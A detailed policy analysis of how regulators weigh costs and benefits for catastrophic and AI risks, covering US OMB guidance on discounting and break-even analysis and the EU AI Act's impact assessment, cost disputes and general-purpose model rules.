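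Discounting matters most for distant harms. A loss of $1 trillion a hundred years from now has a present value of about $1.2 billion at 7%, $52 billion at 3% and $138 billion at a constant 2%. The 2023 schedule would have given more than $138 billion, because its rate falls after year thirty. The rate falls to account for uncertainty about the right rate. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. The average rate is 4%, but averaging the two present values gives the same result as a constant rate of about 2.7%, because the 6% case contributes almost nothing. Cordes accepts that the literature offers some support for declining rates, but he thought OMB had given little justification for the particular schedule in its draft. The choice of discount rate may matter less for AI. If the feared disaster is ten years away, the same $1 trillion loss has a present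 value of $508 billion at 7% and $820 billion at 2%.

When effects are irreversible, an analysis also needs to include what economists call real option value, the value of being able to decide later, when one knows more. Suppose that releasing a technology now would bring $100 billion in benefits, with some chance of an irreversible harm of $1 trillion. If the choice is now or never, release makes sense as long as the chance of harm is below 10%. But if waiting a year would cost $9 billion and reveal whether the harm is real, waiting is better than releasing now whenever the chance exceeds about 1%. Between 1% and 10%, a regulator who ignored the option to wait would approve release even though waiting is better.

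The logic also applies to the rule itself. The 2003 text mainly treats the money companies spend on compliance as irreversible, which is a reason to postpone the rule and study the problem, although agencies must also weigh the harm that delay allows. In 2023 OMB put more emphasis on irreversible harm, warning that delay may then lead to large losses.

Counting foreign effects can raise the estimated loss from a disaster by a factor of 25. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so a disaster that killed a million people in proportion to population would kill about 40,000 Americans. At $10 million a life, the loss is $400 billion to the United States and $10 trillion to the world. Under the 2003 Circular A-4, an agency can report both numbers, but its main estimate should use the U.S. loss. In 2023 OMB let agencies include worldwide effects in the main estimate in some circumstances,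 for instance when doing so might persuade other countries to regulate the same problem. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that this wording survived the comment period.

### What advocates for catastrophic risk asked for

The Legal Priorities Project, a research group that has since become the Institute for Law and AI, commented on the 2023 draft. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) set out its requests in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*. They welcomed a footnote in the draft that invited agencies to consider how a catastrophe would affect future generations, but asked OMB to require analysis of long-run effects, with a minimum time frame. They also asked it to say clearly that "important" effects include threats to humanity's survival, even very unlikely ones.

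They also asked for better guidance on how to recognize an irreversible outcome and value the options it destroys. One of their examples was releasing an AI model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), since nobody can recall them once others have copies.

Winter and colleagues' boldest request was a discount rate of zero for irreversible effects. They argued that the investment argument for discounting fails when a rule concerns a permanent loss, because nobody can invest an extinct species. They acknowledged a standard objection, raised by Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell in 2007, that a zero rate can justify postponing protection. If each year of delay would let a program save slightly more lives, and later lives count as much as present ones, the agency should always wait another year.

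They also asked that every rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk require a full analysis, even if the rule cost little. They based this on the 1993 executive order's wording about rules that may "adversely affect in a material way" public health or safety. That wording fits a rule that creates a danger better than one that reduces it.

OMB's final text kept the footnote, under which an agency whose rule might prevent a catastrophe "may" find it appropriate to count the long-run effects on people not yet born. OMB also told agencies not to end the analysis just before benefits or costs would change the result. This partly addresses the concern about short time frames, but OMB set no minimum time frame. It mentioned the view that discounting the welfare of future generations is unethical, but did not adopt a zero rate. All of this lapsed with the 2023 version, including the footnote,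 and is not in the text now in force.

### Break-even analysis

When an agency can't quantify a benefit, both versions of the Circular let it use break-even analysis. For a disaster, the method is a short formula.

Let L be the loss from a disaster, p its probability in a given year without the rule, and q its probability with the rule. The rule lowers the expected loss by (p − q) × L a year. If the rule costs C a year, it pays for itself when

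(p − q) × L ≥ C, or equivalently p − q ≥ C / L.

A rule that costs $100 million a year and guards against a $1 trillion disaster therefore has to cut the annual probability by at least 1 in 10,000. If the disaster would cost only $10 billion, the rule has to cut it by at least 1 in 100. The agency can usually estimate C and at least bracket L, and it never has to state p.

The formula needs some adjustments. If the rule has other benefits, the agency subtracts them from C. If the rule creates a new danger, for example by delaying a useful medicine, the agency adds the expected harm to C. Discounting also matters when the agency pays now to prevent a much later disaster. To break even, a rule with a one-time cost of $100 million today must cut the probability of a $1 trillion disaster in a hundred years by about 0.2 percentage points at a 3% discount rate, and by almost 9 percentage points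 at 7%.

It often helps to write the reduction p − q as e × p, where e is the share of the risk that the rule removes. The test then becomes e ≥ C / (p × L). Because e cannot exceed 100%, a rule fails the test whenever p is smaller than C / L, even if it removes the risk entirely.

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner, then a federal judge, worked backwards from spending to probability. Dividing what a government spends each year to prevent a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause gives the annual probability that the spending implies. A government that spends $10 million a year to prevent a $1 trillion disaster is acting as if that spending removes a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Anyone with a better estimate of the risk can then argue that the spending is too high or too low.

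### A border rule and the number it left out

After 2001, the Department of Homeland Security had to justify many rules without a usable estimate of how often terrorists would attack. One was the land-border part of the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative, which the department finished in 2008. It required people entering from Canada or Mexico to show a passport or another approved document. Many American and Canadian citizens had been used to crossing with much less.

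Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the research organization RAND analyzed the rule in a 2008 paper, *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*. They took the expected annual loss from terrorism in the United States from a model built by Risk Management Solutions, a company that sells such models to insurers. The loss was $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on the dollar values they assigned to deaths and injuries. They then asked what share of that loss the rule had to prevent to cover its cost, which was roughly $350 million a year by their figures.

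| Assumed level of terrorism risk | Expected loss per year | Share the rule must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Half the model's estimate | $1.4–2.6 billion | 14–26% |
| The model's estimate | $2.7–5.2 billion | 7–13% |
| Twice the model's estimate | $5.4–10.4 billion | 3.5–6.6% |

To judge whether the rule was worth its cost, a reader of the table still has to decide whether better documents at land crossings would prevent about a tenth of the country's terrorism losses. Someone who expects attackers to fly in, carry genuine passports or already live in the United States will doubt it. Someone else may think that officers who spend less time checking unfamiliar birth certificates will have more time to question suspicious travelers. The calculation contains no evidence for either view. The share of losses the rule must prevent also depends on the insurance model. If the model overstates the risk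 by a factor of two, that share doubles.

Even so, a break-even figure can be very informative when readers have something to compare it with. In 2011, John Mueller and Mark Stewart applied the method to the whole increase in American homeland security spending since the September 11 attacks. They concluded that the spending would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year of the kind that failed in Times Square in 2010, or more than four a day, to be worth the money. Readers can see that this is implausible without a precise estimate of the terrorist threat.

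### The 2020 memo on regulating AI

OMB has also written guidance about AI rules. On November 17, 2020, Russell Vought, then budget director and again since 2025, issued memo M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. It carried out part of a 2019 executive order by President Trump. Agencies considering rules for AI in the private sector were to weigh ten principles, among them public trust, public participation, scientific integrity, fairness, safety, and benefits and costs.

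Vought's main instruction on costs and benefits was to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace. A diagnostic program that makes mistakes may still make fewer than a tired doctor, and in that case a rule that keeps it off the market would lead to more missed diagnoses. Vought told agencies that they did not have to mitigate every foreseeable risk, and he warned them against a precautionary approach that would hold AI to "an impossibly high standard".

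This guidance is of little use for catastrophic risk. The memo covers only "narrow" AI, which performs specialized tasks. It expressly excludes, as too theoretical for the purpose, general AI that could match people across many fields or improve its own abilities. That exclusion was ordinary for a budget office in 2020, but most of the current worry about catastrophe is about this kind of system.

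Few agencies did what the memo required. Those with regulatory powers had until May 2021 to publish plans listing their authority over AI and the rules they were considering. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University checked in 2022 and found plans from only 5 of the 41 agencies they examined. Signs that agencies follow M-21-06 now are hard to find. OMB may still regard it as valid, but none of the memos OMB has listed since January 2025 refers to it by title, and those whose titles mention AI deal mainly with how the government uses and buys the technology.

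### When nobody agrees on a probability

In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described deep uncertainty as a situation in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. Terrorism comes close to fitting this description, and advanced AI probably does too, since researchers disagree about whether the worst outcomes are possible.

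Break-even analysis seems well suited to this situation because it doesn't require anyone to agree on the probability. Extinction is a hard test of the method. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. After months of argument, neither group had changed the other's estimates much.

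At $10 million a life, the death of 340 million Americans is a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. A rule costing $1 billion a year then breaks even if it cuts the annual risk by only about 1 in 3.4 million. If the superforecasters are right, and their estimate of 0.38% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, that is about 0.6% of the risk. If the specialists are right, it is less than 0.1%. The eightfold disagreement over probability therefore hardly affects the result, which depends mainly on whether the rule reduces the risk at all. A rule that drove development toward less careful companies or countries might increase the risk by just as much.

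The $3.4 quadrillion is also more than 100 times what the United States produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. The $10 million figure reflects tiny individual risks, and economists have no good evidence that it holds for everyone dying at once. OMB conceded in 2023 that it is hard to find out what people would pay to avoid a risk that has no precedent or that falls mainly on future generations. In a 2009 paper on climate change, Martin Weitzman showed that, under common assumptions about risk aversion, a small but persistent probability of total ruin can make the expected loss infinite. The calculation would then imply spending nearly everything on prevention. Critics such as William Nordhaus replied that this follows only under special conditions. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, made a more cautious argument in a 2025 paper. He noted that the United States gave up about 4%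 of its output in response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and argued that if AI is at least that dangerous, spending on a similar scale could be worthwhile. His argument leaves open how much that spending would reduce the risk.

Some philosophers and lawyers conclude that an agency that doesn't know the probability of a disaster should stop calculating and take precautions. Under the maximin rule, a formal version of this idea, the agency chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that the rule is reasonable when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, some options have unacceptable outcomes, and decision-makers care little about the gains they might give up by following the rule. The third condition is the most contentious for AI, because people who hope it will lead to cures for cancer care a great deal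 about those gains.

Sunstein has moved between these positions for years. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defended a limited precautionary principle, under which officials should take very unlikely disasters seriously because of their size, pay extra as insurance, and spend money to keep options open. In *Maximin* (2020) he called the maximin rule generally a terrible idea for regulation, because it can sacrifice large and probable benefits to avoid a remote harm. He accepted that it can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities and the worst case is catastrophic, but less so if avoiding the harm is very expensive. He also pointed out that new technology may bring "miracles" whose probabilities are as unknown as those of the disasters.

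Maximin has another weakness that matters for most safety rules. A duty to test or report makes a disaster less likely without ruling it out. The worst case under the rule is then the disaster plus the cost of the rule, which is slightly worse than the disaster alone. A regulator who applied maximin strictly would therefore reject the rule and support only measures that make the disaster impossible, such as a complete and effective ban. Anyone defending a modest safety rule has to argue that it makes the disaster less likely.

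This raises the objection about false precision again. Cordes used the phrase for OMB's proposed discount rate of 1.7%, which was based on market data for government bonds, and there is much less evidence for any probability of AI catastrophe. But leaving the probability out doesn't help, because the agency's decision implies one anyway, just as it implies a price for a life. Presenting a range with its sources is a workable compromise, provided that the agency also shows the points in the range where its decision would change, which OMB called "switch points" in 2023.

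Researchers have begun to produce such ranges for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three colleagues, proposes a method borrowed from the nuclear industry. Assessors would trace the steps from an AI system's abilities to a particular harm, judge the likelihood and severity of each path, and record their reasons. The result would still rest on judgment, but a critic could dispute one step instead of the whole estimate.

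The Forecasting Research Institute took a more direct approach in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), asking 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI models could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. If the models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA were screened, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

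A break-even analysis leaves those quantities blank. The safeguards would cut the annual risk by 1.1 percentage points. At $10 million per death, 100,000 deaths come to $1 trillion, so the safeguards would be worth about $11 billion a year, or about $440 million if only American deaths count. The estimates may well be wrong, since they are guesses about something that has never happened. They also quickly became outdated. The typical forecaster had not expected AI to match the virologists before 2030, but tests showed that a model OpenAI released in April 2025 had already done so.

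## The impact assessment for the EU AI Act, 2020 to 2021

On April 21, 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a single law on artificial intelligence for every sector of the EU economy. The proposal would ban four practices, including social scoring by public authorities. It would also impose duties on companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and add no requirements for most other AI. The Commission published an impact assessment the same day, after its own reviewers had rejected an earlier draft.

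### Two drafts and two opinions

The Commission had asked for views well before it wrote the analysis. Its White Paper of February 2020 drew comments from more than 1,250 people and organisations, and its outline of the assessment drew over 130 more. The department for digital policy sent a draft to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board on November 18, 2020. The Board discussed it on December 16 and gave a negative opinion.

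Both of the Board's opinions are in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021). The Board's complaints are the best evidence of what the rejected draft lacked:

- The department described the legal form of each option but not enough of its content, left some options out, and did not explain why it had discarded others.
- It gave no firm reason for choosing the four practices to ban.
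- It did not properly define or justify the list of high-risk systems or the duties attached to them. Nor did it explain how anyone could reliably identify a high risk in systems that are complex, unpredictable and always changing.
- It did not make clear how large the fixed costs would be, or whether they would shut small firms out of the market.
- It did not explain how the Act would fit with planned rules on liability and product safety.
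- It made too little use of the consultation, especially the views of small firms, and did not say what success would look like.

The Board also asked about the risk that companies would develop some high-risk systems outside Europe and about what the Commission could learn from the United States, China and South Korea.

The department submitted a new draft on February 23, 2021, ten weeks after the meeting. The Board reviewed it in writing and gave a positive opinion, noting "substantial changes and significant improvements". The Board still objected that the department had not justified its cost figures or given their sources. The Commission's cover page for the two opinions is dated March 22.

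### What the Commission repaired

The published version, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), answers several of the complaints. It opens with a timetable for the AI Act, the liability rules and the revised product-safety laws, and explains that the three would complement each other. It also has a section on discarded options, a chapter on monitoring, and five options with their contents:

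| Option | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Create a voluntary label for trustworthy AI |
| 2 | Regulate particular problems one at a time, such as face recognition in public places |
| 3 | Impose mandatory requirements on high-risk AI |
| 3+ | Do the same, and add voluntary codes of conduct for other AI |
| 4 | Impose mandatory requirements on all AI |

The Commission chose option 3+. It spent thirteen pages on option 3, and in its second opinion the Board no longer criticized the bans or the high-risk list. The Board had asked why the first draft banned four practices. The April proposal also banned four, so the department seems to have improved its reasons for the bans without changing their number.

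On foreign competition, the Commission argued that foreign suppliers would have to meet the same requirements to sell in the EU, while European firms could ignore the requirements when selling elsewhere. It conceded that a few products might become unprofitable, such as a recruitment program that makes money only if the supplier doesn't have to prevent it from discriminating against women. The Commission openly made a moral choice in that case, writing that the right not to suffer discrimination should prevail over the lost business.

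The Board's influence is most direct in the treatment of small firms. In its second opinion, the Board asked for a better discussion of the "combined effect" of the costs and the planned support for these firms. The published assessment includes a passage on this that uses the same phrase. In it, the Commission concludes that the support would not completely offset the costs and that some small firms might stay out of certain markets. One page earlier, the Commission states that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). The department probably added the later passage for the Board and left the earlier sentence unchanged.

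### The costs and benefits in the Board's annex

The Board attached the department's own tables of costs and benefits to its second opinion. They give these figures for the preferred option:

| Effect | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Complying with the requirements | €6,000–7,000 per application, once |
| Complying, recurring cost | €5,000–8,000 per application |
| Verifying compliance | €3,000–7,500 per application |
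| Auditing a quality management system | €1,000–2,000 a day at first, then €300 an hour |
| Staff for public authorities | 1–25 people per member state and 5 at EU level |
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Not quantifiable |
| Higher trust and legal certainty | Not directly quantifiable |
| Higher uptake of AI | Not directly quantifiable |
| More beneficial applications | Not quantifiable |

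In the published assessment, the Commission raised its figure for EU-level staff from 5 to 10 and explained that the recurring cost is the time users spend on human oversight. The costs to suppliers look modest but are not trivial for the smallest. At the top of the ranges, compliance and verification would cost €14,500 for one application. By the Commission's figures, that is 8% of the average yearly value added of a small or medium-sized enterprise (€174,000) and 21% of that of a firm with fewer than ten employees (€69,000).

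A note under the benefits table defines its two labels. "Not quantifiable" means impossible to calculate, and the department's example is the economic value of avoiding a breach of fundamental rights. "Not directly quantifiable" means that a calculation would need far more data or a great many assumptions. The department put safety and fundamental rights in the same row, and so treated both as impossible to calculate. That is defensible for the right to a fair trial, but much less so for deaths and injuries, to which regulators routinely assign a monetary value.

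The published assessment gives one large benefit figure, in a footnote to the section on economic impacts. The footnote cites a 2020 analysis suggesting that a common EU framework on ethics, compared with separate national measures, could add €294.9 billion to the EU's GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. That figure is an estimate of the gain from acting together, not of the harm that any of the Commission's five options would prevent.

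A year later, the Commission did put a number on legal certainty in its assessment of liability rules for AI. The table in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022) gives a gain of €500 million to €1.1 billion in the value of the EU's AI market, from greater legal certainty, less fragmented law and higher consumer uptake. Officials assumed that the new rules would add 5% to the part of the market they thought legal uncertainty affected. The Board doubted the estimates' credibility, noting that the supporting study had not modelled the options as the assessment described them. This reaction may help explain why a department would rather write "not directly quantifiable". But the 5% gave the Board a definite assumption to question, and the 2021 table had no such figure.

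The Commission could also have run a break-even analysis in 2021 without estimating any benefit. Its highest cost estimate for the mandatory part of the preferred option was about €600 million in 2025, with €500 million for compliance and €100 million for verification, excluding human oversight. Voluntary codes could raise compliance costs to a theoretical maximum of €3 billion, but no company would have to join them. If a life is valued at €10 million, the mandatory part would break even by preventing 60 deaths a year, or other harm of the same value. Readers could then have judged whether faulty medical software, wrongful arrests and biased hiring cause that much harm.

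### Where the cost figures came from

In its second opinion, the Board asked the department to set out its sources and explain where its cost estimates differed from those in the supporting study. The published assessment identifies the study and the method. The Brussels think tank CEPS wrote the study, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), with two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. Andrea Renda, who had scored the Commission's early assessments in 2006, led the work.

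With both documents, a reader can retrace the €6,000–7,000. Renda and colleagues started from an imaginary AI system that costs €170,000 to build. They took that figure from price guides on the websites of three companies that sell marketing and software services. They considered the exact amount unimportant, because they asked experts to judge the cost of compliance as a percentage of it. Next they estimated how many minutes each task would take, priced the time at €32 an hour, and added outside services and extra staff:

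| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the system's price. At a workshop during the study, most experts thought €32 an hour was too low for people with AI skills.

The Commission then removed the two largest items, reasoning that users, not suppliers, pay for human oversight and that any competent supplier already makes sure its product is accurate and robust. That left about €10,800. The Commission subtracted roughly another third for things companies would do anyway, leaving €6,000–7,000. It treated this as 4–5% of the cost of a €170,000 system, although the share is nearer 3.5–4%. Applying 4–5% to a forecast of €65 billion in AI spending in 2025 gave about €3 billion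 if the law covered all AI. The Commission then assumed that 5% to 15% of AI would count as high-risk, which reduced the estimate to between €100 million and €500 million.

Two of these steps have little evidence behind them. The reduction of a third comes from a model in which Renda and colleagues assumed that existing practice could save a company at most half the cost. They assigned the full saving to the IT industry and smaller savings to other sectors based on how much data they use, and assumed that those sectors would gradually catch up by 2025. Nobody had measured what companies were doing. The Commission's only reasoning about the share of high-risk systems was that they would be exceptional. Renda and colleagues used 10% and admitted that the true share was unknown.

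The verification cost of €3,000–7,500 is the fee for an outside inspector to spend one to two and a half days reviewing one product's documents, at €400 an hour. The study also estimates that a company with no quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how it designs and tests products) would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and certify its first product, then €71,400 a year. These numbers came mainly from one expert at Philips, who had in mind a medical device maker with 100 employees, but six of the eleven respondents to a workshop survey found them the most realistic.

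The Commission left out most of that cost. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), the Commission's staff said that most companies making AI systems already had quality management systems, so counting the cost would be "misleading". In the assessment, the Commission makes this argument for two groups, manufacturers whose products already need outside inspection and suppliers of face recognition for public places. A start-up selling software to screen job applicants belongs to neither group, but the proposal also required it to have a quality management system.

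Renda and colleagues put the total cost for the EU in 2025 at €1.45 billion, more than twice the Commission's highest figure for the mandatory duties. They counted all five requirements and assumed that every high-risk system would need an outside inspection, whereas the Commission's plan let most suppliers check their own systems. Their total still leaves out legal fees and the cost of launching a product late.

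### The €31 billion estimate

Few people had raised costs during the consultation. Renda and colleagues read 408 position papers and found that up to 84% did not explicitly mention costs. Costs drew more attention in July 2021, when *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) made headlines by estimating that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Benjamin Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF.

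The study team answered through CEPS on September 24. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explained that Mueller had apparently applied the team's 17% to all AI spending, although the main duties covered only high-risk systems, and had ignored what companies already did. The study's tables support this explanation, since their high estimates for 2021 to 2025, for all AI and with nothing subtracted, add up to €31.3 billion.

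Adding up the same yearly figures under other assumptions shows how much each one matters:

| Share of AI covered | Existing practice subtracted? | Forecast of the AI market | EU compliance cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | High | €31.3 billion |
| All | Yes | High | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | No | High | €11.0 billion |
| 35% | Yes | High | €8.5 billion |
| 10% | No | High | €3.1 billion |
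| 10% | Yes | High | €2.4 billion |
| 10% | Yes | Low | €1.0 billion |

The share of AI that counts as high-risk changes the estimate tenfold, choosing one market forecast over the other more than doubles it, and accounting for existing practice changes it by about a quarter. Adding outside inspections, as Renda and colleagues counted them, would raise the €2.4 billion estimate to €4.4 billion.

The 35% comes from Mueller, who defended his estimate in Tech Monitor. He called the 10% arbitrary and argued that sectors making up as much as 35% of the economy fell under the Act's high-risk headings. Regulators could also lengthen the list later. CEPS replied that the Act covers particular uses within a sector, not whole sectors. In education, for example, only systems that assess students or decide who gets a place would count. CEPS has the stronger argument, and even at 35% the total is about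 a third of the headline figure. But CEPS accepted that researchers could reasonably dispute its 10%, so neither side had a good estimate of the high-risk share, the number that mattered most.

A Commission official told Tech Monitor that suppliers have to make accurate and robust products anyway to compete. Mueller replied that, if so, there was less need for a law. The official answered that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on the good will of companies. Both had a point, because whatever companies already do reduces a rule's benefits as well as its costs. The Commission subtracted existing practice from the costs but could not do the same for the safety benefits, which the department had called impossible to calculate.

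Mueller had also written that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS objected that he had probably added its highest set-up cost to its yearly cost. However, Renda and colleagues had done the same sum, and gave €264,400 to €401,450 as the first-year cost for a company of 100 people with no quality management system. Mueller's mistake was applying the figure to firms with up to 50 employees. For a firm of 50, the study gives €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 if the firm already has a system to upgrade. Even these figures are many times the €14,500 that a reader would get from the Commission's table.

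Haataja and Bryson looked at the costs to individual organisations, criticised both the Commission's analysis and the think tank's, and listed points on which the Commission should say more. Intellera (2022), a consultancy, questioned the study's assumptions that AI companies only break even and that providers and users of AI can count as one group, and built its own model of a smaller AI provider. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021), a follow-up for the Center for Data Innovation, argued that the Act defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a wide range of ordinary software.

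The €31 billion total kept appearing despite corrections. It is in the headline of an industry article in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. In the text, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year. That may be a coincidence, but €3.3 billion is also the study's high estimate for the whole world in 2025, and its matching figure for the EU is about €0.7 billion. The Act also came later than expected. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems did not apply at any point in the five years that Mueller counted.

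### Catastrophic risk and general-purpose models

The executive summary, *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, defines the problem as risks to safety and security and risks to fundamental rights. The section on safety impacts, about a page long, covers death, injury and material damage from AI in products and services. Its most serious example is software that runs critical utilities. The section does not address how likely a disaster is, how large the loss might be, or how far the Act would reduce the risk, and the estimates of costs and benefits include no figure for any of these. The Board did not ask for such figures in either of its opinions.

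When the Commission asked members of the public which use of AI worried them most, the most common answer in Renda and colleagues' count was autonomous weapons, from 41 respondents. Another 28 mentioned critical infrastructure, including nuclear power. The proposal did not cover AI built only for military use.

The Commission called AI a "general-purpose technology", a term economists use for inventions with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity. A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, is a single trained model that many companies can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI had introduced one, GPT-3, about six months before the department submitted its first draft. OpenAI had also responded to the White Paper, and Renda and colleagues quote its suggestion that the EU fund a permanent secretariat to measure and spot-check AI.

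None of the five options dealt specifically with such models, and the cost method made little allowance for them. Renda and colleagues assumed that the duties would apply only to products sold to end users, since anything developed earlier in the chain would become subject to the rules when it reached the market. They listed the use of pre-trained systems among the things they could not predict, and warned that a company building on one might struggle to document its training data. But their estimated compliance costs rise in proportion to the price of the system, so a model that cost €170 million to develop would count as 1,000 ordinary systems, with about €29 million in compliance costs. The method cannot account for dangers that such a model poses but 1,000 small systems do not.

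A break-even calculation would not have justified the Act as a defence against catastrophe. The Act would have had to reduce the annual probability of a €1 trillion disaster by about 0.06 percentage points to justify €600 million a year in mandatory costs. Rules for recruitment software and exam marking would hardly affect that probability. Parliament and the Council later added duties for general-purpose models without a full impact assessment.

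### The four questions

1. **Was an analysis required?** Yes, under the Commission's own guidelines, and the Board made the department do it twice.
2. **Did it state assumptions about the probability of a catastrophe, the loss, and how far the rule would reduce the risk?** No. The Commission stated its assumptions about compliance costs in enough detail for readers to redo the arithmetic, but the department's table listed the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable".
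3. **Did outsiders contest those assumptions?** They had none about catastrophe to contest, and the critics in the cost dispute did not complain of the gap. They fought over the cost assumptions in detail. Mueller also disputed one benefit, telling Tech Monitor that there was no evidence that a lack of public trust was holding back European AI.
4. **Did the measure change as a result?** The Board's criticism clearly changed the assessment, but there is little sign that it changed the proposal. Parliament and the Council later narrowed the definition of AI and exempted some listed uses that pose no significant risk. Both changes reduce the share of AI that the Act covers, which was the main point of the cost dispute. But companies and governments also wanted them for the sake of legal clarity, so it is hard to credit the argument over the assessment with either.

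## EU rules made without a full assessment: general-purpose AI models and the 2026 amendments

The 2021 impact assessment did not cover the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the part of the Act that deals most directly with catastrophic risk, because the Commission had not proposed them. Parliament and the Council wrote those rules during the negotiations of 2022 and 2023. In 2026 they amended the Act, again without an impact assessment, although this time the Commission had proposed the changes.

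### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal attached duties to particular uses of AI, but a general-purpose model has no single use. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested that such a system should not fall under the Act merely because someone might put it to a high-risk use. France took over the chair in 2022 and moved the text toward covering such systems. The position that the Council adopted on December 6, 2022 would apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had worked out how, following a consultation and a "detailed impact assessment".

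OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. In June 2023 Parliament voted to write duties for the developers of "foundation models" directly into the Act. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for these models and asked for codes of conduct instead. The negotiators settled on December 9, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. They dropped the Council's plan for a detailed assessment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide by its research service, lists the chapter on general-purpose models among the changes Parliament and the Council made to the Commission's text.

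### The presumption and the duties

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report and correct serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack (Ebers 2024, *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

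A model is classed as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. That is hard to measure, so regulators presume that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The threshold is roughly thirty times the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, which took about 3 × 10^23. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold without a new law from Parliament and the Council.

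The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give examples of systemic risk that include help with making biological weapons and loss of human control over a model. The legislators set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Ebers points out that, oddly, the Act generally defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but defines systemic risk by the effect on the EU market or on society, without mentioning probability.

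Ebers complained in 2024 that developers had no guidance on what a systemic risk was or how to reduce it. Independent experts, working with the Commission, supplied much of that guidance in July 2025 in a voluntary Code of Practice. It names four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signatories promise to estimate the probability and severity of each, in numbers or in words, and to report to the Commission's AI Office. They therefore have to state assumptions that the legislators never stated, though outsiders may see only summaries.

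### The reasons given for 10^25

The published explanation for the threshold is short. In recital 111, the legislators treat training computation as an approximation of capability and call 10^25 an initial threshold, which the Commission should adjust as hardware and methods improve. After the December 2023 deal, the Commission added in a page of questions and answers that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood their capabilities well enough to rule out systemic risk.

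That explains why the threshold was not 10^26, which would have missed both models, but not why a model just below 10^25 is safe enough to be exempt from the extra duties. Neither text compares the danger at different thresholds or estimates how many developers would have to comply and what it would cost them.

In the 2016 Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making, Parliament and the Council promised to assess their own "substantial" amendments when they consider this "appropriate and necessary". Each institution decides which of its amendments are substantial, so the promise is very hard to break. The Commission may also supplement its own assessment, either on its own initiative or at the invitation of Parliament and the Council.

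Neither Parliament nor the Council appears to have published an assessment of the general-purpose chapter. Parliament was capable of writing one, as its research service showed in September 2024 by publishing a complementary impact assessment of the Commission's AI liability proposal, a less prominent measure that the Commission later withdrew.

The legislators' best defence is that the models were changing too fast. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when Parliament was still drafting its position, and an assessment begun that winter would have described models already out of date. This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of what the models could do, but a weaker reason for publishing no assessment. The final negotiations alone lasted six months, and the Council had asked for an assessment when it took its position.

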